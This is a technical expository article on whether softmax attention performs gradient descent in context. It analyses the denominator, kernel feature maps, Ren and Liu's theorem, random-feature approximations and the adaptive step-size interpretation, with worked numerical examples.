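Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies each exponential and the denominator by $e^c$, so the weights don't change. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) uses this to simplify a derivation by dropping every part of the score matrix that is the same for all demonstrations.

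A shift of this kind occurs whenever all the keys move by the same vector $u$, since every score then changes by $q \cdot u$. For a gradient step the keys are training inputs, and moving them changes the learned weights by $\big(\sum_i v_i\big)\, u^{\top}$. If the two values in the example are changed to 2 and 0, linear attention gives 2 for the query $(1, 0)$ and softmax gives 1.46. Adding $(1, 0)$ to both keys raises the linear output to 4 but leaves the softmax output at 1.46. With the original values, $+1$ and $-1$, the shift would not have changed the linear output either, because they sum to zero.

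Adding a constant to the values also affects the softmax and linear layers differently. When the values change from $+1$ and $-1$ to 2 and 0, the softmax output rises by exactly 1 for every query, from 0.46 to 1.46 for $(1, 0)$ and from 0.76 to 1.76 for $(2, 0)$. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* uses this symmetry as an alternative to clipping, since a model can shift all its stored values and subtract the shift from its output. The linear layer lacks this symmetry because adding a constant to the targets changes its slope, so its output rises by 1 for the query $(1, 0)$ and by 2 for $(2, 0)$.

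### The head must always attend to something

The query $(0, 0)$ has score 0 with both keys, so the linear layer outputs 0 and the demonstrations have no effect on this query. Softmax gives each key a weight of one half, so with the values 2 and 0 it outputs their average, 1. Softmax weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, attributes attention sinks to this constraint. Trained models learn to place the unneeded weight on one uninformative token, called an attention sink, which is often the first in the sequence.

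*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests the explanation on a task where the head has something to add only at a position marked by a trigger. At every other position, trained single-layer softmax models put nearly all their weight on the first token, with almost no variation over 1,000 test examples. Models with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and has no denominator, reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on that token.

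The swap removes both the exponential and the denominator, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the algebra can. With the exponential alone, a head's output could vanish if all its scores were very negative. The denominator prevents this, because the weights then sum to 1 and only the differences between scores matter.

A softmax head can output almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a token whose value is close to zero, whereas an example with value zero has no effect in a gradient step.

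### Demonstrations displace the rest of the prompt

Dai and colleagues read linear attention as a zero-shot term plus an update from the demonstrations. The corresponding split for softmax attention comes from work on fine-tuning with few parameters. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, analysed prefix tuning, which places trained key and value vectors in front of a model's own. The algebra is the same when the additional keys and values come from demonstrations. Let $A_R$ be the softmax output over the test input's own tokens, $A_D$ the output over the demonstrations, and $Z_R$ and $Z_D$ the two sums of exponentials. Then

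$$A(q) = \big(1 - \lambda(q)\big)\, A_R(q) + \lambda(q)\, A_D(q), \qquad \lambda(q) = \frac{Z_D(q)}{Z_D(q) + Z_R(q)} .$$

He et al. contrast prefix tuning with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA adds to the matrix's output and leaves the original output unscaled. Prefix tuning multiplies the original output by $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ depends on the query.

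For example, suppose the test input has one token of its own, with key $(0, 1)$ and value 4, in addition to the two original demonstrations with values $+1$ and $-1$.

For the query $(1, 0)$, linear attention gives 0 without the demonstrations and $0 + 1 = 1$ with them. Softmax gives 4 without them, because a single token receives all the weight. The demonstrations alone would give 0.46, and they receive 79% of the weight, so the combined output is $0.21 \times 4 + 0.79 \times 0.46 = 1.21$. Adding the demonstrations therefore lowers the output by 2.79, even though their own output is positive. This can't happen in a gradient step, where the change in output equals the update's own output and so always has the same sign. For the query $(0, 1)$, the demonstrations receive 58% of the weight.

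Part of the original computation survives. The factor $1 - \lambda(q)$ is the same for all the test input's own tokens, so the ratios between their weights don't change. The combined output lies on the straight line between the two separate outputs.

The proportions also depend on how much text the prompt contains, since every extra token adds to $Z_D$ or $Z_R$. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) treats this as a defect of prefix tuning and proposes computing the two outputs separately, then mixing them with a constant $\lambda$. It also replaces the prefix's contribution with a trained matrix that acts on features of the query, so the prefix no longer reduces the attention weight on the text.

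### What authors claim when they drop softmax

These consequences bear on the claim that a real transformer layer, which uses softmax, performs a gradient step. They don't refute the theorems of Dai and colleagues or von Oswald and colleagues, which concern layers without softmax.

Dai and colleagues call the linear form a relaxation for qualitative analysis and concede that the mechanism of standard attention may be more complex. But in their abstract they write without qualification that "Transformer attention has a dual form of gradient descent", which is true of the relaxed layer. Their experiments compare in-context learning with fine-tuning in pretrained GPT models that keep softmax. This can show that the two procedures have similar effects, but it can't test an identity that the models' attention layers don't satisfy.

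In their main text, Von Oswald and colleagues depart from the standard layer only by dropping softmax. They are more candid in an appendix, where they call this "a major departure from classic Transformers". They defend the choice on the grounds that linear transformers have proved competitive with softmax ones. But two architectures can perform equally well while computing different functions, so this supports studying linear transformers but doesn't show what softmax transformers do.

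They also trained a single softmax head on the same kind of regression tasks as their linear layer. It could not match the loss of one gradient step, even after they retuned the learning rate and the initial weights. A second head narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They speculate, but did not test, that the drop in performance is negligible in deep and wide transformers.

Irie and colleagues do not need to justify removing softmax, because they start from a linear layer trained by gradient descent and rewrite it as attention without softmax. Softmax is a problem only for arguments in the opposite direction, from a model's attention to a gradient step. Such an argument needs either a bound on the error from removing softmax or a different gradient step that softmax attention does perform, and Dai and colleagues provide neither.

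## Do kernel feature maps restore the identity?

Kernel features restore the identity for the exponential but not for the denominator $Z(q)$. Attention with exponentiated scores and no division gives exactly the output of a linear layer on features after one gradient step. No feature map can account for the division by $Z(q)$. However, a layer with one extra output can compute both the numerator and $Z(q)$, and dividing the first by the second gives the softmax output.

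We divide every query and key by $\sqrt{\tau}$ to shorten the formulas, so $\kappa(q, k) = \exp(q \cdot k)$. The running example is still the prompt with keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, values $+1$ and $-1$, and $\tau = 1$.

### The features of the exponential

When the query and the key are single numbers, the power series splits into a dot product term by term:

$$e^{qk} = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{q^n}{\sqrt{n!}} \cdot \frac{k^n}{\sqrt{n!}}, \qquad \phi(x) = \Big(1,\; x,\; \frac{x^2}{\sqrt 2},\; \frac{x^3}{\sqrt 6},\; \dots\Big).$$

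For vectors, the features are all the products of coordinates, with similar constants. With the query $(1, 0)$ and the key $(1, 0)$, the terms up to degree 4 add up to 2.708, close to $e = 2.718$. With the query $(2, 0)$ and the same key, these terms give 7 instead of 7.39, because larger scores need more terms for the same accuracy.

No finite list of features gives the kernel exactly. For the $n$ inputs $0, 1, \dots, n-1$ on a line, the $n$-by-$n$ matrix of kernel values has entry $e^{ij} = (e^i)^j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. This is a Vandermonde matrix, and it has rank $n$ because the numbers $e^i$ all differ. If the kernel were a dot product of $D$ features, the rank could not exceed $D$, which is a contradiction when $n = D + 1$.

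The linear layer in the exact identity therefore has infinitely many weights. The $N$ keys and $N$ values still determine its update $\sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top}$, and attention computes the product of this matrix with $\phi(q)$ without explicitly constructing the matrix or $\phi(q)$.

### Gradient descent on a function

Instead of handling an infinite matrix, one can take gradient steps on the prediction function itself. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, use this method, called functional gradient descent. The functions in question are sums of terms $c\,\kappa(\cdot, x)$, together with their limits, and the kernel supplies a norm that measures their size. Under that norm, the direction that raises the value $f(x_i)$ fastest is the function $\kappa(\cdot, x_i)$. One gradient step on the summed squared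 error is then

$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\big)\, \kappa(x, x_i),$$

where $r$ is a step size. For the plain dot product in place of $\kappa$, this is ordinary gradient descent on the weights of a linear regression.

Cheng and colleagues prove that a stack of attention layers without a denominator can carry out these steps for any kernel. Their construction is essentially that of von Oswald and colleagues, with the kernel in place of the dot product. The weights start at zero, so the value matrix only has to multiply the label slot by $-r$. After $\ell$ layers, the label slot of demonstration $i$ holds the remaining error $y_i - f_\ell(x_i)$, and the label slot of the test token holds $-f_\ell(x)$.

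In the running example, with the values as labels and $r = 0.5$, the function after one layer is $f_1(x) = 0.5\,(e^{x \cdot k_1} - e^{x \cdot k_2})$. At the two demonstrations it equals $0.86$ and $-0.86$, which leaves errors of $0.14$ and $-0.14$. The second layer uses these errors to bring the predictions to $0.98$ and $-0.98$.

With softmax, the same weights give the same update, except that $1/Z(x)$ multiplies the sum. Cheng and colleagues call the two algorithms "very similar", which is true of their form. But because $1/Z(x)$ depends on where the function is evaluated, the step no longer follows the gradient under the kernel's norm with a fixed step size.

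The construction is also optimal when the labels come from a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal) with covariances given by the kernel. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the demonstrations. For a small enough step size, each layer multiplies the vector of errors by $(I - rK)$. The corrections over many layers form a geometric series that converges to $K^{-1}$, and the prediction converges to the best possible one given the demonstrations.

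Cheng and colleagues tested this on inputs from the unit sphere, with labels from three processes (linear, ReLU and exponential) and four kinds of attention (linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax). Excluding softmax, the most accurate attention was the one that matched the process that generated the labels. On exponential labels, softmax was more accurate than exponential attention with three layers and six or more demonstrations, even though exponential attention is the exact gradient method. With 14 demonstrations, the two were nearly equal in accuracy from six layers on, and with 6 demonstrations, exponential attention was the most accurate from five layers on.

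They conjecture that softmax implements an algorithm that needs fewer steps but uses the demonstrations less efficiently. Whatever the explanation, the results show that the denominator changes what a trained model computes, which can help when the model has few layers.

The same scheme covers several heads because the sum of two kernels is a kernel, so a layer with one linear head and one exponential head takes a gradient step for the combined kernel. When the labels had a linear part in two input coordinates and an exponential part in three others, the two-head model did better than either kind of head alone.

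In the classification result of Dragutinović and colleagues, the labels themselves can serve as values. At zero weights, the layer assigns probability $1/C$ to each of $C$ classes, so the cross-entropy error signal of demonstration $i$ is proportional to $y_i - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}$, where $y_i$ is the one-hot label and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The $-\frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}$ term shifts every class score by the same amount, which does not change the probabilities that the final softmax computes from the scores. The prediction is therefore the same as that of kernel attention with values $y_i$.

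### Ren and Liu's theorem for softmax attention

These results leave out the denominator. Ren and Liu set out to cover the whole softmax layer, with whatever weights training has produced. Their dual model is $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, a linear layer on the features of the exponential kernel. It receives the query as its test input, and its loss is the inner-product loss on the demonstrations' keys and values, divided by $\eta D$:

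$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\frac{1}{\eta D} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \cdot W\phi(k_i),$$

with learning rate $\eta$. Theorem 3.1 in their paper is that the output of one softmax attention layer equals the output of the dual model after one gradient step on this loss, where "$D$ is a constant".

The proof has two halves. The gradient of the loss is a sum of outer products, so one step from the starting weights $W_0$ gives

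$$\widehat W = W_0 + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top}.$$

For the other half, write the softmax output with the same features, again letting $R$ stand for the test input's own tokens:

$$A(q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)} \sum_{j \in R} v_j\, \phi(k_j)^{\top} \phi(q) + \frac{1}{Z(q)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top} \phi(q).$$

The two expressions agree if

$$D = Z(q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_0 = \frac{1}{Z(q)} \sum_{j \in R} v_j\, \phi(k_j)^{\top}.$$

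The algebra is correct for any one query, but $D$ is not a constant. Ren and Liu's appendix defines it as the sum, over all keys, of the inner product of the key's features with the query's features, which is $Z(q)$. The loss therefore depends on the test input that the trained layer will receive.

In the running example, $D$ is $e + 1 = 3.72$ for the query $(1, 0)$ and $e^2 + 1 = 8.39$ for the query $(2, 0)$. The matrix trained for $(1, 0)$ gives the correct output of 0.46 for that query. For $(2, 0)$, it gives $(e^2 - 1)/(e + 1) = 1.72$, which is outside the range of the values, whereas softmax attention gives 0.76.

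The starting weights $W_0$ depend on the query in the same way, and also on the demonstrations, because $Z(q)$ includes their keys. Ren and Liu, however, interpret $W_0$ as the information available without demonstrations, and describe different demonstrations as moving the model in different directions "from the same initialization". In the earlier example, the test input has one token of its own, with key $(0, 1)$ and value 4. Without demonstrations, softmax attention outputs 4 for the query $(1, 0)$, but the theorem's starting weights give $4/4.72 = 0.85$. The theorem's update from the demonstrations adds 0.36, which gives the correct total of 1.21, but the demonstrations actually change the output by $-2.79$, from 4 to 1.21.

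The same dependence arises in the paper's extension to several layers. There the dual model must produce the next layer's demonstrations as well as the test token, and each demonstration has its own denominator $D_i$. Ren and Liu obtain a demonstration's output by subtracting the untrained model's prediction from the trained one's and multiplying the difference by $D/D_i$. This correction is right, and it shows that one trained matrix cannot produce the outputs for two queries without a different factor for each.

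A further extension adds the feed-forward network that follows attention. Each of its ReLU units is on or off, and for a fixed pattern of active units, the network is a linear map plus a constant. Ren and Liu include this map in the targets of the dual model. The pattern depends on the attention output, which depends on the query, so the targets change with the query as well.

### Why a query-dependent update explains nothing

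Suppose we allow the weight change to depend on the query. Let $h$ be any vector at all, and let $q$ be a nonzero query. Then

$$\Delta W = \frac{h\, q^{\top}}{\lVert q \rVert^2} \qquad \text{gives} \qquad \Delta W\, q = h\, \frac{q^{\top} q}{\lVert q \rVert^2} = h .$$

The source of $h$ doesn't matter. If a table of random numbers assigns the output 7 to the query $(1, 0)$, the weight change $(7, 0)$ reproduces that output. This change is also a gradient step on the inner-product loss $-h \cdot (Wq)$ with step size $1/\lVert q \rVert^2$. So every function of the query "performs gradient descent" in this sense, including functions that ignore the demonstrations.

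The linear-attention identity is nontrivial because the demonstrations fix one matrix that gives the right output for every query. If the matrix could be chosen after the query, a suitable one would always exist.

Theorem 3.1 is less trivial than this extreme case because its matrix depends on the query only through the number $Z(q)$, and the direction of the update, $\sum_i v_i \phi(k_i)^{\top}$, is the same for every query. The proof shows that the softmax output is proportional to the output of a real gradient step, with a factor that varies from query to query.

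Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, use a matrix of the unrestricted kind. They consider a transformer block, in which a feed-forward network with first weight matrix $W$ receives the attention output. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the last token $x$ alone, and $A(C, x)$ the output when a context $C$ precedes it. They show that the block gives the same result without the context if the weights change by

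$$\Delta W = \frac{W \big(A(C, x) - A(x)\big)\, A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2} .$$

This is the formula above, with $h = W(A(C, x) - A(x))$ and $A(x)$ in place of the query. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ returns $h$, which is exactly what the context added. Computing $\Delta W$ requires first running attention over the full context for this particular $x$. The next token needs a different matrix, so the update can't replace the prompt.

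Dherin and colleagues also build up the context one token at a time and write each change as a gradient step with step size $1/\lVert A(x) \rVert^2$. The loss at each step is linear in the weights, with coefficients equal to the negative of the change the new token caused. This loss does not measure how well the model fits the examples.

They point out that their result assumes nothing about attention and would also hold for a recurrent network. They take this as a hint that in-context learning depends less on the internals of attention than on neural networks' ability to transfer a change of input into a change of weights. A simpler explanation is that the formula holds for any two vectors $A(C, x)$ and $A(x)$, as long as $A(x)$ isn't zero. Because it holds for every possible context layer, the result can't be used to distinguish a layer that learns from its context from one that doesn't.

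Their experiments use a one-block transformer trained on linear regression tasks:

- The loss computed from the prompt and the loss computed from $\Delta W$ without the prompt coincide at every checkpoint of training. The algebra guarantees this.
- The change in $\Delta W$ from each additional demonstration shrinks as the context grows, on average over 100 trials, which they compare to gradient descent converging. But the size of this change is proportional to the change in the attention output. In a softmax average over $n$ similar tokens, a new token receives a weight of about $1/n$, so the output settles down whether or not anything is learning.
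- As the number of examples grows, the test loss under $\Delta W$ falls in a similar way to the test loss after fine-tuning $W$ on the same examples, one at a time with learning rate 0.01. Here the algebra doesn't determine the result. However, the loss under $\Delta W$ is just the loss of the model with its prompt, so the comparison shows only that prompting and fine-tuning both improve with more examples.

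Dherin and colleagues list some of these restrictions themselves. The result covers a single block, the last input token and the first generated token.

### The repair: one extra output and a division

No feature map can absorb the denominator so that one matrix serves every query without correction, because a gradient step is additive on any features. In the running example, adding the demonstration with key $(1, 0)$ and value 0 lowers the softmax output for the query $(1, 0)$ by 0.20. Adding it to a prompt that contains only the demonstration with key $(1, 0)$ and value $+1$ lowers the output by 0.5. The factor $1/N$ of an averaged loss can't make up the difference, since it is the same for every query.

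The denominator is itself a kernel sum, though, with every value equal to 1. So append a 1 to each value, and let the linear layer have one more output:

$$\tilde v_i = \begin{pmatrix} v_i \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widetilde W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top}.$$

The matrix $\widetilde W$ is one gradient step, from zero weights and with step size 1, on the inner-product loss with targets $\tilde v_i$. For any query,

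$$\widetilde W \phi(q) = \begin{pmatrix} \sum_i \kappa(q, k_i)\, v_i \\ Z(q) \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing the other entries by the last one gives softmax attention exactly. The demonstrations alone determine $\widetilde W$, and it serves every query.

In the running example, the enlarged layer outputs $(1.72, 3.72)$ for the query $(1, 0)$ and $(6.39, 8.39)$ for $(2, 0)$. The ratios, 0.46 and 0.76, match the softmax outputs. A demonstration with value 0 can change a softmax output because its enlarged target, $(0, 1)$, isn't zero and so still contributes to the gradient step.

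The other tokens of the prompt now provide proper starting weights, $\widetilde W_0 = \sum_{j \in R} \tilde v_j\, \phi(k_j)^{\top}$, which do not depend on the demonstrations within this layer. For the test input with one token of its own, the starting weights map the query $(1, 0)$ to $(4, 1)$, and dividing the first component by the second gives the zero-shot output of 4. The demonstrations add $(1.72, 3.72)$, which changes the output to $5.72/4.72 = 1.21$. However, the last token in a prompt usually attends to itself as well, so its own key and value are part of $\widetilde W_0$.

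Computing attention this way is not new. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, designed a transformer that reads a text from left to right and keeps two running sums,

$$S = \sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top} \qquad \text{and} \qquad z = \sum_i \phi(k_i),$$

and outputs $S\phi(q)/(z \cdot \phi(q))$. These sums are the upper rows and the last row of $\widetilde W$. Their purpose was speed. With a finite feature map, the cost of each new token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

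The division weakens the gradient-step reading. The layer takes its step on the numerator and the denominator separately, and no term in the loss contains their ratio, which is the model's output. The last row also trains toward the target 1 at every demonstration, a target unrelated to the task.

Softmax attention corresponds to the enlarged layer only after exactly one gradient step. Replacing the inner-product loss with squared error leaves the first step from zero unchanged. With a small enough step size, further steps bring the last output to 1 at each demonstration, where dividing by it has no effect, and the other outputs to the values. The limit is kernel regression without a denominator.

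### Finite feature maps

A computer can store the linear layer only if $\phi$ is finite-dimensional. Any such $\phi$ makes the enlarged-layer form exact for its own kernel, so the remaining question is how closely that kernel approximates the exponential.

Katharopoulos and colleagues applied $\phi(x) = \mathrm{elu}(x) + 1$ to each entry, which gives $1 + x$ for positive entries and $e^x$ for negative ones. The features are always positive, so the denominator can't be zero. The map defines a kernel rather different from the exponential kernel, although Ren and Liu list it among the maps that approximate that kernel. For the query $(1, 0)$, the features are $(2, 1)$, and the kernel values for the two keys are 5 and 4. The output is $(5 - 4)/(5 + 4) = 0.11$, whereas softmax gives 0.46. The enlarged-layer identity holds exactly for a transformer with this map, but that transformer is a different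 model from one with softmax.

Random features aim at the exponential itself. One version starts from

$$\exp(q \cdot k) = e^{\lVert q \rVert^2/2}\; e^{-\lVert q - k \rVert^2/2}\; e^{\lVert k \rVert^2/2} .$$

The middle factor is the average of $\cos(w \cdot (q - k))$ over vectors $w$ with independent standard normal entries. The addition formula for the cosine splits each such term into a cosine feature and a sine feature. With $m$ of these trigonometric features, the standard deviation of the estimate, relative to the true kernel value, is

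$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{\rho} + e^{-\rho} - 2}{m}}, \qquad \rho = \lVert q - k \rVert^2 .$$

The estimate is exact when the query equals the key and poor when they are far apart. Far-apart pairs have small kernel values, and the estimates of those values can be negative because a cosine can be negative. If a prompt has many keys far from the query, the estimated denominator can come close to zero or change sign.

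Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, avoided this with positive random features. Their transformer, the Performer, uses

$$\phi_w(x) = \exp\!\big(w \cdot x - \lVert x \rVert^2/2\big)$$

for $m$ random vectors $w$, with a factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ on each feature. The error follows from one fact about normal vectors, that the average of $\exp(w \cdot a)$ is $\exp(\lVert a \rVert^2/2)$. Let $s = q + k$. For one draw,

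$$\phi_w(q)\,\phi_w(k) = \exp\!\big(w \cdot s - (\lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert k \rVert^2)/2\big).$$

Setting $a = s$ shows that the average is $\exp(q \cdot k)$, so the estimate is right on average. Setting $a = 2s$ shows that the average of the square is $\kappa^2 \exp(\lVert s \rVert^2)$. The variance is therefore $\kappa^2 \big(\exp(\lVert s \rVert^2) - 1\big)$, and averaging over $m$ independent draws divides it by $m$. The relative error is

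$$\sqrt{\frac{\exp(\lVert k + q \rVert^2) - 1}{m}} .$$

| Query | Key | $\lVert k + q \rVert^2$ | Features for 10% error | Error with 1,200 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 2 | 640 | 7% |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 4 | 5,400 | 21% |
| $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 8 | 298,000 | 158% |

Positive features thus have their largest relative errors where the query and key are long and point the same way, which is where attention puts most of its weight. The errors are also skewed. For one draw, the median of the product is $\exp(-\lVert s \rVert^2/2)$ times its mean, which is a ratio of 0.14 for the second row of the table and 0.02 for the third. With too few features, the estimate of a large kernel value is usually too small and occasionally far too large.

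For a head of the original size, with $d = 64$ and independent entries of variance 1, $\lVert q \rVert^2$ is about 64 before scaling and about 8 after it. The same holds for the key, so $\lVert k + q \rVert^2$ is typically near 16, and an error of 10% would take roughly 890 million features. Queries and keys in trained models need not have these lengths. Part of the error also cancels in the division, because the numerator and the denominator use the same random draws; with a single key in the prompt, the ratio is exact for any features. A model trained with random features from the start can also adapt to the kernel they define. But for a model trained without them, a few hundred features approximate the softmax only very roughly, even though the kernel estimate is unbiased.

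Drawing the vectors $w$ orthogonal to each other reduces the error, since two orthogonal vectors can't both point along $s$. Ren and Liu mention this option and the later simplex random features of Reid, Choromanski and colleagues (2023). These spread the vectors out further by pointing them at the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

Such arrangements correlate the vectors in blocks of $d$. Because the features are positive, the covariance of two estimates can't fall below $-\kappa^2$, so the relative variance can't fall below $\big(\exp(\lVert s \rVert^2) - d\big)/m$. For $d = 12$ and $\lVert s \rVert^2 = 4$, the number of features needed for a 10% error drops from 5,400 to 4,300 at best. For $\lVert s \rVert^2 = 8$, the reduction is less than half a percent.

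### Ren and Liu's test

Ren and Liu checked their theorem on a single attention layer trained for linear regression, with 11-dimensional inputs and one-dimensional labels. Each prompt had 15 demonstrations and a test token with its label set to 0. Because the exact dual model is infinite-dimensional, they replaced softmax with 1,200 positive random features, 100 for each of a token's 12 dimensions.

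They measured how well these features reproduce softmax by repeating the estimate 50 times for each number of features. The errors in the attention weights and in the outputs both fell as the number of features grew, and were low at the largest numbers tested. They noted that some of the larger attention weights were still inaccurate at 1,200 features, which the error formula predicts.

They then built the dual model from the trained layer and a test prompt, and trained it on the 15 demonstrations. Its prediction became identical to the layer's output. The same happened on a cosine task with 127 demonstrations, on an exponential task with 511, and with a feed-forward network added.

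Theorem 3.1 and the appendix give a match after one gradient step, but the main text reports it "after $N = 15$ epochs". An epoch usually means one pass through all the training data. Fifteen such passes would make the demonstrations' contribution 15 times too large, because the gradient of the inner-product loss never shrinks. The paper doesn't define "epoch" for the dual model, but there are also 15 demonstrations, so the reading that fits the theorem is one update per demonstration. Because the gradient of this loss does not depend on the weights, those 15 updates add up to exactly one step on the full sum.

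The match shows little more than that the code is correct. The trained layer was itself a Performer with the same features as the dual model, and the experimenters computed $D$ from the test query, so the two sides are the same expression in a different order and must agree for any weights. Ren and Liu themselves remark that a randomly initialized layer would also work. The experiment doesn't test ordinary softmax, and with only one test query per prompt it can't reveal that $D$ depends on the query. If a second query had been passed through the same trained dual model, the prediction would have been wrong by the ratio of the two denominators.

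Ren and Liu tried to generate each prompt from a different regression task, as von Oswald and colleagues had done, but found that a single layer couldn't learn this. They therefore used one fixed task throughout, which is a further limitation because the layer could store the answer in its own weights instead of learning from the demonstrations.

They also derive a bound on how well the dual model generalizes from $N$ demonstrations. The bound is for the model that minimizes the inner-product loss over weight matrices up to a given size. Because that loss is linear in the weights, the minimizer points in the same direction as one gradient step from zero, so the bound applies to a rescaled version of the update. With keys of bounded length, the gap to the best possible loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the bound leaves out the denominator, and the loss measures alignment with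 the value vectors, which may have little to do with the correct label.

Ren and Liu make more practical use of the theorem by improving the loss and changing attention to match. Because the inner-product loss has no lower bound, they added a penalty on the size of the weights, with strength $\alpha$. In attention, this multiplies the contribution of the test input's own tokens by $1 - \alpha$. On the regression task, positive values of $\alpha$ gave worse results, but negative values, which reward large weights, sped up training. They concede that this runs somewhat against their intention and suggest that a nonzero $\alpha$ helps by giving the attention matrix full rank.

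A second modification borrows negative samples from contrastive learning, a training method that pushes unrelated examples apart. It subtracts a small amount from the lowest attention weights, which can then become negative. This made training slightly faster on the linear task but gave worse results on the cosine task. A third modification passes the keys or values through a small additional network.

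They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, with each modification on four language-understanding datasets. In its best setting, the additional network beat the unmodified model on all four, for example with 71.1% accuracy against 68.2% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The penalty helped on three, with a negative $\alpha$ on two of them and a positive one on the third. These results use the best of several settings for each dataset, so part of the gain may come from that selection. The additional network also adds parameters, which could help whether or not attention is taking a gradient step.

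## Can the denominator be read as an adaptive step size?

Softmax attention outputs the result of a kernel gradient step divided by $Z(q)$. Dragutinović and colleagues move this division into the step size, so that the layer takes a smaller step when $Z(q)$ is larger. Their algebra is exact. Two other exact derivations also make the denominator part of a gradient step, but their steps update the output for a single query, or the query itself, instead of a layer's weights.

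### A step on a kernel classifier

The classifier is a linear layer on the features of a kernel. It starts from zero weights and takes one step of size $\eta$ on the cross-entropy loss, averaged over $N$ demonstrations with inputs $x_i$ and one-hot labels $y_i$. For a test input $x$ the class scores are then

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N g(x, x_i)\, y_i ,$$

up to a shift that is the same for every class. Dragutinović and colleagues choose the Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, which falls off with distance:

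$$g(x, x_i) = \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

They assume that all inputs have length 1. The squared distance is then $2 - 2\,x\cdot x_i$, and the kernel splits into a constant and an exponentiated score:

$$g(x, x_i) = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{x\cdot x_i/\sigma^2}.$$

Substituting this into the class scores gives

$$\frac{\eta}{N e^{1/\sigma^2}} \sum_{i} e^{x\cdot x_i/\sigma^2}\, y_i .$$

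A softmax head with the labels as values and an output scale $c_\eta$ computes

$$\frac{c_\eta}{Z(x)} \sum_{i} e^{x\cdot x_i/\sigma^2}\, y_i , \qquad Z(x) = \sum_i e^{x\cdot x_i/\sigma^2}.$$

The sums are the same, so the two outputs agree when the factors in front agree:

$$\eta(X) = \frac{c_\eta\, N\, e^{1/\sigma^2}}{Z(x)} = \frac{c_\eta\, N}{\sum_i g(x, x_i)} .$$

This is the context-adaptive learning rate. In its last form, it is $c_\eta$ divided by the average similarity between the test input and the demonstrations. The head has to learn only two numbers in training, the width $\sigma$ and $c_\eta$. A scale on the query-key matrix sets $\sigma$, and a scale on the value and output matrices sets $c_\eta$. A linear attention head learns only a step size.

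The step above also works without the unit-length assumption, because the exponential is a kernel for inputs of any length and the step works for any kernel. One can use $\kappa$ directly and set $\eta = c_\eta N/Z(x)$. Unit length only allows one to call the kernel Gaussian, and *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) notes the same equivalence on the unit sphere. For other lengths, the exponential is a Gaussian multiplied by a factor for each vector that depends on its length, as in the formula behind random features. The query's factor cancels in softmax, but the keys' factors don't. With $\sigma = 1$, a key of length 2 gets $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ times the weight of a key of length 1 at the same distance from the query.

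Dragutinović and colleagues defend the assumption that the keys have equal lengths by pointing to layer normalization. But layer normalization rescales the activation vector before the key and query matrices act on it, so it doesn't by itself make the keys equal in length. Their own model has no layer normalization and doesn't need it, because they draw all inputs from the unit sphere.

The formula also omits a term. In their model the test token is one of the rows of $X$, so it attends to itself. Its label slot holds zeros, which add nothing to the numerator, but its score with itself adds $e^{1/\sigma^2}$ to the denominator. The step size of the actual layer is therefore

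$$\frac{c_\eta\, N}{1 + \sum_i g(x, x_i)} .$$

The next table shows both versions for $\sigma = 1$ and $c_\eta = 1$. The prompt has one demonstration of class A at $(1,0)$ and one of class B at $(0,1)$, and the fixed step uses $\eta/N = 1$. Each pair gives the scores of A and B.

| Test input | Kernel values | $\eta(X)/N$ | Fixed step | Softmax | Softmax with test token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
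| $(1, 0)$ | 1, 0.37 | 0.73 | 1, 0.37 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.42, 0.16 |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.67, 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67, 0.82 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.27, 0.33 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | 0.14, 0.37 | 1.99 | 0.14, 0.37 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.09, 0.24 |

The input $(-1, 0)$ is far from both demonstrations, so its step size is the largest. Without the test token in the denominator, softmax separates the two classes by 0.46 for both $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, although only $(1,0)$ coincides with a demonstration. Including the test token reduces the gap to 0.27 for $(1,0)$ and 0.15 for $(-1,0)$, so the prediction for the distant input is less confident.

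### The denominator cannot change the top class

In every row of the table, the same class has the highest score in all three columns. This is true in general because, for each test input, $Z(x)$ is a single positive number, and dividing all the class scores by it doesn't change their order. So a softmax head and a fixed-step kernel classifier of the same width always predict the same class, for any positive step size.

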